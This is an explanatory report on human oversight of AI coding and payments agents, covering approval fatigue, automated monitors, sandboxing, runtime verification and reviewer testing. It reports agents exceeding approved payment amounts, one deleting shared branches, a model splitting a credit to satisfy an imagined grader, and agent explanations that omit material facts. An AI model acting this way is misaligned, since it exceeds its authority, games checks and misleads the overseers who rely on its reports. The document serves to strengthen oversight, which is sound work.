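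CodeBuddy has a safeguard for approvals that turn out to be too broad. Suppose a developer has permanently allowed the agent to fetch documentation from a certain web address. If a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require new approval, even though the command starts the way the developer approved. This works only if the monitoring software recognises the file write as suspicious. The developer can also write rules that deny certain actions outright, such as deleting whole folders.

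In IMDA's example, CodeBuddy explains a line of code full of symbols in a few plain sentences. The user reads that the agent will back up the database, compress the copy, save it under today's date and leave the original unchanged. Most people would find this much easier to judge than the code. But the explanation describes the backup as "a read-only operation", which is true only of the original database. The command creates a second full copy of the data, and the explanation omits who else can open the folder where the copy is saved.

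Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let the agent edit a prototype freely but require more approvals where it can reach live systems or passwords. Somebody has to tighten the settings when the prototype becomes a product. The design is sensible, but IMDA gives no figures on how often CodeBuddy's users refuse a request, so the case doesn't show whether people use it well.

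### Anthropic's data on experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on a similar product. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The Claude Code data covers whole sessions, almost all of them programming. The API data covers a wider range of uses, but only as single actions that the researchers could not link into tasks. Anthropic's model Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it directly.

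When Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

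The conclusion is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A user who has turned off approval prompts can also stop the agent partway only by interrupting it, so she would probably interrupt more even if she watched no more closely.

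The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on an agent to recognise its own limits, but most of the questions had little to do with safety. The agent offered the user a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

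On the public API, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product and sells more if customers let agents work for longer. Its data show what users do, but not whether those who stopped approving each action caught more of the harmful actions.

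### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate may only mean that most commands are harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some requests. However, a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design.

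The experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

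The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem. Perhaps they couldn't read the commands, or didn't care about code that wasn't theirs. Developers might do better on their own projects, where a mistake would affect them, but they would have to do much better for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

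Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval prompts lead to unsafe behaviour but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that fatigue is only part of the problem and that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's point about operators who must check a machine that does their job better than they do. As the agent does more of the work, the developer follows less of it and loses practice, so she is least prepared to intervene when she is most needed. She also wants the refund page finished, yet she is supposed to question the software that is finishing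 it.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of agents for much of this. Companies mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and how much work they complete, and treat oversight as something separate. Training could make the problem worse. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If the model's developer counts that approval as a success, later versions will learn to write more summaries that are easy to skim and fewer that make people stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but don't present a measured case of it.

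The paper's direct evidence on approval fatigue is fairly thin. For the claim that users stop paying attention to what they approve, the paper cites Anthropic's engineering post, an online encyclopedia with no named author, a working paper on traps for AI agents, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the claim better than any of these.

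Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence that developers take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them experienced programmers. These developers did far more than click "approve". They set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. But some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and others, as Mitchell and colleagues note, assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

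Mitchell and colleagues propose design changes that interrupt the habit of agreeing. The software could prompt the developer to record her own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to state what assumption her approval rests on. It could group related changes so that she reviews them together. It could plant known errors and, if she misses one, prompt her employer to give her a break or a different task. Employers could rotate reviewers, stop rewarding sheer output, and separate reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval.

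Some of these ideas suit large decisions better than small ones. For example, reviewers won't write down an independent view before each of 200 shell commands. Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Many of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

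One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the plan unfolds. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since the developers interviewed had already adapted by limiting the agent in advance and trusting its tests.

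### Less human review without more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a software company using coding agents heavily did not undo more of its code. If thinner oversight were letting many more serious errors through, that number should have risen. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.) The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

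Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this was due to AI, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect on an individual developer's output is an increase of 46%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
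| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A revert happens when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A stable revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden rise in obvious breakage, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It provides very little evidence about undiscovered security holes or working code that nobody at the company understands.

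Developers can also fix a bad change with another change. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all pull requests had grown 1.8-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though they call this evidence suggestive. Reverts per developer also rose 1.4-fold, an increase that the share of changes reverted can hide.

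The revert rate also can't show whether human review was useful. Automated review expanded as human review shrank, so it may have caught the errors people used to catch. Or people may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts. The company could find out by sending a random sample of changes to reviewers with plenty of time and counting the defects they find.

Reviewers elsewhere are stretched too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest, though longer changes might explain part of that decline. Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence in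 the other direction. They found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

None of this contradicts the experiment on dangerous commands. Code review happens after the agent has written the code, when a revert can restore the code but not a database that the agent deleted along the way.

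### What people still decide under each remedy

Companies have four main ways to reduce the number of prompts, and each leaves a different decision to the person:

| Remedy | What the software does | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-placed prompts | Lets routine actions run | Whether to allow each risky action |
| Plan review | Waits for approval before work starts | The goal and the approach |
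| Isolated environment | Blocks access beyond certain files and servers | Where the boundary lies, and whether the agent may cross it |
| Automated first review | Uses another model to check actions | The rules, and what to do when the agent gets stuck |

Showing reviewers fewer prompts can make oversight safer as well as more convenient. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that sends her everything can be less safe than one that sends her less. Going by the testers' results, a developer who has already answered 50 prompts might have roughly a 5% chance of catching a dangerous command, compared with 17% if the software had shown her only a few risky actions, including that one. Even then, she would approve the command about five times in six. An organisation could start with Singapore's four triggers when deciding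 which actions to show reviewers.

People seem more willing to exercise judgement when reviewing plans, given that users reject 39% of them. Plan review works well for catching a wrong approach but less well for catching a wrong detail. Anthropic describes a user who asked its agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own machine. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine. The plan has to name what the agent will delete, and a control outside the model has to stop the agent from deleting anything else.

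Isolating an agent makes many approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that isolation reduced prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The agent can work freely in one folder and contact only approved servers, and the operating system enforces both limits. Both are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out secret keys, and one with access to all files could escape the network limit. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting that lets it edit files and run routine commands in its workspace but makes it ask before using the internet or going beyond that workspace, according to OpenAI's help page on permissions.

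With isolation, the developer is mostly "in command", in the FSB's sense, and "in the loop" only at the boundary. A network limit could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database from reaching the cloud provider, unless someone had put that provider on the approved list. The agent can still ruin whatever is inside the boundary, and a developer who needs it to work on live systems has to give it access beyond the boundary. Someone also has to configure the isolation for each new capability.

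An automated reviewer can be the first to check actions that would be too awkward to perform in isolation. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits within the project without review, while a second model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

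In Anthropic's early tests, this system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, too few to slow users down much. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action.

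The system did much better than people in the later experiment, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out every unflagged session, so it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

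Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The safest arrangement would probably combine the remedies, starting with isolation because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on a model's judgement. Automated review can then handle most actions that have to reach outside the isolated environment. Developers would see a prompt perhaps once or twice a day, for something like deleting live customer records, and their employers should make sure they have five minutes to review it.

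## Turning a written requirement into tests: a payments agent

An approval prompt helps only if it appears for the right actions, so somebody has to define those actions precisely enough for software to recognise them. In a hypothetical example, a furniture company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and sends the money. The company's policy has one sentence on oversight: "High-risk payments need human approval."

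An experienced accountant would probably apply this sentence sensibly, but nobody can test it as it stands. Two auditors could disagree about whether a €9,000 payment was high-risk, and the agent could count a manager's month-old email as approval.

### Making the rule precise

The company has to settle what each part of the sentence means. It could decide as follows:

| Part of the rule | Precise meaning |
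|---|---|
| "High-risk payments" | Payments of more than €10,000, or of any amount to a bank account the company has never paid before |
| "human" | An employee other than the one who requested the payment |
| "approval" | A recorded yes within the previous 24 hours for this exact payment, with the same payment number, amount and account |
| "need" | Without such an approval, the payment tool refuses, even if the reason is that nobody answered |

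These are business decisions, and another company might choose €2,000 or 48 hours. An auditor can look up each of them in the trace. As a logical condition that every payment in the trace must meet, the rule looks like this:

`pay(p, x, b, r, t) ∧ (x > 10,000 ∨ new(b, t)) → ∃ q, s: approve(p, x, b, q, s) ∧ q ≠ r ∧ t − 24h ≤ s < t`

The symbols ∧, ∨, → and ∃ stand for "and", "or", "if ... then" and "there exists". The left side is true when the agent makes payment number p at time t, sending x euros to bank account b at the request of employee r, and either the amount is over 10,000 or the account is new. The right side is true when some person q other than r approved the same p, x and b at an earlier time s, at most 24 hours before the payment. Because p, x and b appear on both sides, an approval for a different amount or account does not count.

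The condition already covers unanswered requests, because if nobody answers, the trace contains no approval and a high-risk payment would break the condition. An enforcement point can therefore check the same condition before each payment and refuse any payment that would break it.

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. Software compares a system's trace with a formal condition, either while the system runs or afterwards. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic, which deals with order and time, as the dominant language for specifying such conditions for agents.

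### Checking a trace by hand

Ms Keller works in purchasing and Mr Ortiz in finance. This is the agent's trace for one Monday, when it paid only accounts that the company had paid before:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Ms Keller requests payment 71, €12,400 |
| 09:40 | Mr Ortiz approves payment 71, €12,400 |
| 10:05 | The agent makes payment 71, €12,400 |
| 11:20 | Ms Keller requests payment 72, €3,900 |
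| 11:21 | The agent makes payment 72, €3,900 |
| 14:00 | Ms Keller requests payment 73, €14,000 |
| 14:30 | Mr Ortiz approves payment 73, €14,000 |
| 15:10 | The supplier emails a corrected invoice for €14,600 |
| 15:12 | The agent makes payment 73, €14,600 |

Payment 71 is over €10,000, and someone other than Ms Keller approved the same amount 25 minutes earlier, so it meets the condition. Payment 72 is small and goes to a known account, so it needs no approval. Payment 73 is a violation because the only approval is for €14,000. The company may well have owed €14,600, but a fraudster could have sent the "corrected" invoice, and Mr Ortiz never saw it.

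Agents make similar mistakes in tests. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on tasks at two simulated banks, where some actions required approval for a specific amount. On nine tasks audited for violations, Gemini 4 Argon broke this requirement in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it carried out such an action, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In 31 of the 41 violations, the agent acted without prior approval. In one case, Gemini transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised, although it could see that a revised request was still pending.

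Five of Sol's violations were payments $20.47 below the approved amount. The furniture company's condition would also forbid these, which might be a problem for a finance department that takes early-payment discounts. The company could change one part of the condition to allow lower amounts, but it has to decide this before the test, or the developer and the auditor will argue about it afterwards.

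Checking only the final balances would miss many violations of procedure. A payments agent could send every supplier the right sum without asking anyone for approval. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial tasks with prescribed steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps.

The trace also has to contain the information that the tests check. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs against five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. None of the 6,899 runs they took from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contained an explicit approval, because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The rules therefore flagged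 every action of a risky type. They caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

A narrower rule, similar to the company's clause on new accounts, flagged only transfers to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison had only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell significantly when Kekatos and colleagues pooled runs from many models.

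Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in a trace, including the time, the recipient and an approval identifier. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined had real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a 24-hour limit. They tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves, and the software correctly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. Approvals were also missing from the three benchmarks, but they are not missing from all agent traces. In τ-bench, which simulates multi-turn customer service conversations, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

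### A loophole and its repair

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €15,000 and the agent pays it as two sums of €7,500. Neither payment exceeds €10,000, and the account is known, so the trace meets the condition and Mr Ortiz hears nothing. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example if the supplier asked for two instalments.

The company can close this loophole with a cumulative limit. A payment would need approval if it and any payments made to the same supplier without approval in the past 30 days added up to more than €10,000. In the formula, x + u > 10,000 replaces x > 10,000, where u is the sum of those earlier payments. The first €7,500 still goes out, but the second would bring the total to €15,000, so the tool blocks it until someone approves it. Approved payments don't count towards the total, because otherwise one large approved order would send every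 small invoice from that supplier to Mr Ortiz for a month.

The repair requires more of the software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that a basic form of temporal logic cannot do arithmetic over a rolling window, so such limits need a richer language. The gate must also handle payments one at a time, because two €7,500 payments will both pass if it checks them before recording either.

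The agent could still pay one supplier nearly €10,000 every 30 days, or about €120,000 a year, without approval. The company could reduce this risk by adding an annual limit or having someone review a sample of small payments.

It is better to find such gaps before an agent encounters them. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for them in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. Cao checked whether a clause covers the situation, whether it settles borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something unstated. Cao identified 17 loopholes from the policies before looking at any agent's behaviour.

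One of the airline loopholes works much like the split payment. The policy barred flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it let customers upgrade those tickets and change flights in higher classes. It did not specify whether an agent could upgrade a ticket and then change the flight. Some agents did and others refused, and both could defend their choice. In the retail tasks, by contrast, the tools closed both gaps by rejecting further changes once an order's status had changed.

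The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised the affected airline tasks individually but did not change the policy. As a result, the upgrade was an acceptable workaround in one task but not in another. The furniture company would make the same mistake if it left the limit unchanged and only told the agent not to split that one €15,000 invoice.

### Testing the gate

The company can now write test cases with known answers. Unless the table shows otherwise, the account is known, there is no approval, and the supplier has received nothing else that month.

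| Attempted payment | Correct result |
|---|---|
| €10,000 | Paid |
| €10,000.01 | Refused |
| €50 to a new account | Refused |
| €12,000, approved an hour ago by a colleague of the requester | Paid |
| €12,000, approved an hour ago by the requester | Refused |
| €12,000, approved 25 hours ago by a colleague | Refused |
| €12,000, when a colleague approved €11,500 | Refused |
| €12,000, when nobody answers the request | Refused |
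| €7,500, then another €7,500 a week later | Paid, then refused |
| An approved €12,000 payment, submitted a second time | Paid, then refused |

The table includes payments that should succeed, because a gate that refused everything would pass all the other tests. The last row shows another gap in the formula, which lets one approval cover payment 71 however often the agent sends it within 24 hours. The company must therefore also require that each payment number is used only once. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a design that prevents this repetition by giving each prepared operation a new identifier. An approval applies to that identifier alone, and the operation can start at most once.

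The company should also check that its tests fail when the gate is broken. A developer can copy the gate, delete the clause about the requester from the copy and rerun the tests on it. The test in which the requester approves her own payment should now fail. If every test still passes, no test covers that clause. Lo and colleagues did this with a formal model of their design, removing one check at a time, and their checking software rejected all ten weakened versions. They note that this method cannot show whether the specification captures the policy people wanted.

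How the gate refuses also matters. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of blocking calls that break a rule. Warning the agent and letting it continue improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst setting for four of them, because they could no longer recover from a mistake. The warning version let a blocked call through if the agent repeated it, so that version would be useless for payments. A payment gate should keep refusing the call, tell the agent what is missing, and let it continue with other invoices.

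### From legal text to checkable rules

The furniture company translated one sentence by hand. Translating a statute or a long manual by hand takes far more work, so researchers have language models do it, with mixed results. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a model turned traffic rules into executable logic. It got 60% of the rules right when it translated them directly, and 75% when the prompt guided it through several stages of reasoning.

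Some translation methods may miss the payments rule's 24-hour limit. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) presents a system that turns policy documents into machine-readable rules, but acknowledges that its compact rule language may not capture time constraints and that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. Software applies a wrong rule consistently, which can make the rule look reliable. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recommends that subject experts write test cases, including unusual ones, and that no rule go into use until it passes them.

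*MANTRA* (2026) automates more of the checking. It takes a manual and separately generates a model of the procedure and a set of checks on the agent's trace, then uses a logic solver to test whether the model and the checks are consistent. Consistency is reassuring, but both could contain the same misreading of the manual. The researchers used MANTRA to build 285 tasks in six fields, from manuals that were sometimes more than 50 pages long.

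Real records provide a more independent check. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared a program for deciding whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized with 10,901 of the companies' own yearly disclosures. The program's results matched 83–86% of them. Adding one transitional provision from outside the main legal text raised this to 89–90%. Someone who tested the program only against their own reading of the main text would not have noticed the omission. The furniture company could run its condition on last year's payments and ask the finance department about every case where its staff had decided differently.

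### What 300 clean trials support

Tests of the gate don't cover everything the agent does. The agent might use a company credit card that the gate doesn't control, or record a new account under an old supplier's name. The company can look for such failures by running realistic invoices through the whole system and counting violations.

Suppose the company runs 300 trials and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at higher rates. The company can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate. When a test finds no violations, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound. One violation in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

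A bound of 1% may not be good enough. If the company makes 5,000 high-risk payments a year, it could still have up to 50 violations a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a violation.

The calculation assumes that the trials are representative. If only ten of the 300 invoices require approval, the other 290 provide almost no evidence about whether the agent obtains it, and the bound for high-risk payments is about 26%. The test set should also include foreign invoices, corrected amounts and approvers on holiday, roughly as often as they occur in the company's work. If the company wants extra trials of rare cases, it should report them separately.

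The trials must also be independent. Running the same ten invoices 30 times each only measures how consistently the agent handles those ten. Grok's 67 attempts without an approval violation would give an upper bound of about 4.4% on its violation rate if they were independent, but they were repeated attempts at nine tasks. Consistency is still worth measuring. GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed 55% of its attempts at Bank-World's single-turn tasks, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only eight of the 25 tasks.

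An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. During Bank-World's development, Gemini considered posting a single $204 credit, reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and posted two smaller credits instead. The customer received the right amount, but the agent had split the credit to satisfy a grading rule it had imagined. In a payments test, a guess like this could cause a violation or keep the test from detecting one.

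Published benchmarks are a useful guide to how often agents break written rules, although their tasks differ from any one company's. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline tasks are procedural, such as getting consent or looking something up first. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a banking agent must first find the relevant policies among 698 documents. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 51.3% as the best score on the current version of that benchmark.

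AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows, measures violations more directly. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that every model it had tested broke some of the business rules. In its September results, GPT-6 Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows without breaking any rules, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%. The remaining workflows include both unfinished work and broken rules, so a company can't read these figures as violation rates.

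The bound from 300 clean trials applies only to the system that the company tested. A new model may have a completely different violation rate, which the old trials did not measure. A new tool can open a route around the gate. If the company starts buying from small suppliers who often change banks, even an unchanged agent will face different invoices. In each case the company needs new trials. It also needs new invoices after fixing a fault that the trials revealed, because repeatedly adjusting the agent until it passes the same 300 fits it to those invoices. The tests of the gate remain valid when the model changes, since a new model does not alter the gate's code.

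Trials before launch can't cover everything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a system might take when it is designed to work without step-by-step instructions. The company should therefore also check its condition against the trace of every real payment.

### Testing the reviewer

The gate can confirm that Mr Ortiz approved a payment, but not that he looked at it. A low override rate, one of the two warning signs in Singapore's framework, may mean that he is rubber-stamping requests or that the agent rarely makes a bad one. Suppose he reviews 10,000 requests and never refuses a good one:

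| Bad requests | Share he detects | Refused | Bad payments approved | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (200) | 90% | 180 | 20 | 1.8% |
| 2% (200) | 30% | 60 | 140 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% (50) | 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.45% |

The careful reviewer in the last row has a lower override rate than the careless one above him. Without knowing how many requests were bad, the company can't tell which reviewer is careful.

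Planted errors solve this problem because the company knows which requests are bad. Over a few months, it could mix 50 faulty requests, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived or an account number with two digits changed, into Mr Ortiz's normal work. If he catches 45, his detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. The company can then use his override rate to estimate how many of the agent's requests are bad. If he refuses 0.6% of the requests that weren't planted and catches about 90% of bad ones, roughly 0.7% of the agent's requests are bad. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that he refuses few good requests.

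In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. A company could therefore raise or lower its detection rate by choosing easier or harder errors, so it should report results by type of error. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The company needs to count such false alarms too, because a reviewer who refused every request would catch all 50 planted errors.

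Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a similar method in its non-binding guide to human oversight under the EU's AI Act. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train the people who will supervise the system. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because the wrong outputs could cause real errors in live use.

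This is safer, but a reviewer who knows he is being tested will probably pay more attention. The furniture company could plant errors in the live queue if the payment tool rejects every planted payment number, even if Mr Ortiz approves it. The company should tell reviewers in advance that it sometimes does this, but not when.

Planting too many errors could also distort the result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers checked drafts more thoroughly when told to expect a higher error rate. They caught a third of the planted errors when they could look up one figure, and all of them when they could look up nine. People may react differently, but it seems sensible to keep planted errors rare and to test Mr Ortiz at his normal pace.

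There is little published evidence from people who supervise agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to measure how much problematic agent activity gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers at AI companies. It reports that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of those reviewers.

### Testing the explanation

The company can test explanations by giving them to people who can't see anything else. For payment 73, the agent might write "Paid invoice 73 in line with policy, after approval." A reader would conclude that nothing was wrong. Software could instead produce "Paid €14,600. Mr Ortiz approved €14,000 at 14:30. The supplier sent a higher invoice at 15:10." A reader who knows the rule can see the violation from this version.

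A proper test could use 40 payments from the company's traces, half of which broke the rule. Readers who know the rule see only the explanations and judge whether each payment complied, and the company checks their answers against the traces. Guessing would get about 20 right. A score of 24 could easily be luck, since its 95% interval is 45% to 74%. A score of 34 has an interval of 71% to 93%, which shows that the explanations help. A fluent but false explanation will tend to lower the score because it leads readers to the wrong answer.

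After reading the agent's explanation for holding a €12,000 payment, readers can also predict whether it would have paid €9,000 to the same account. The company then runs the agent several times with the smaller amount to check their predictions. If the stated reason was the amount but the agent still holds the smaller payment, the real reason was probably something else. The same tests would work for the Minimal Explanation Packet.

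The closest published evidence suggests that better presentation does not guarantee better judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual detailed list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had serious effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The furniture company should therefore count how many payments its readers judge correctly rather than rely on how well they feel they understood the explanation.

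## Certifying agents: the AIUC-1 standard

The furniture company can test its payments agent because it controls the agent, the gate and the records. A company that buys an agent usually has only the seller's word that such tests took place. Certification is meant to give the buyer better evidence. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a certification standard written specifically for agents, but the company behind it also tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance.

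Suppose the online shop buys its refund agent from a vendor that says it tested the agent and found no serious problems. If the agent were also certified, the shop could read the standard the agent had to meet, and an outside assessor would have examined evidence such as settings and logs. The certificate would state which agent it covers and when it expires. The certifier could also withdraw it, whereas a vendor has little reason to withdraw its own assurances. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review bodies that certify AI management systems. The checklist requires these bodies to have a legally enforceable agreement with each client and to keep the authority to refuse or suspend certificates.

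### What developers disclose

Without certificates, buyers depend on what developers choose to publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming skills. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields, such as its tools, approval requirements and emergency stops. They found no public information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240).

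According to the AI Agent Index website, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour. Browser agents operated at the top two levels of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, and users had limited ways to intervene partway through a task.

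Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so missing information doesn't prove that developers skipped the tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. A buyer therefore can't distinguish an untested agent from one whose developer keeps good results private.

Even published results may cover the underlying language model rather than the agent built on it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a researcher said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model. The shop's refund agent could run on a thoroughly tested model and still have a payment tool with no limit.

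### Who wrote AIUC-1 and what it covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, wrote the standard. The company has raised $40 million, and one of its founders was Anthropic's first product hire, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*. Cybersecurity executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC also sells the insurance for AI agents that certification makes possible. In its July 2026 filing to the FSB, *Response to Consultation*, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but its statement of interest did not mention insurance.

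The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | What one of them could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can't show one customer's orders to another |
| Security | 10 | It can't act outside its authorised scope |
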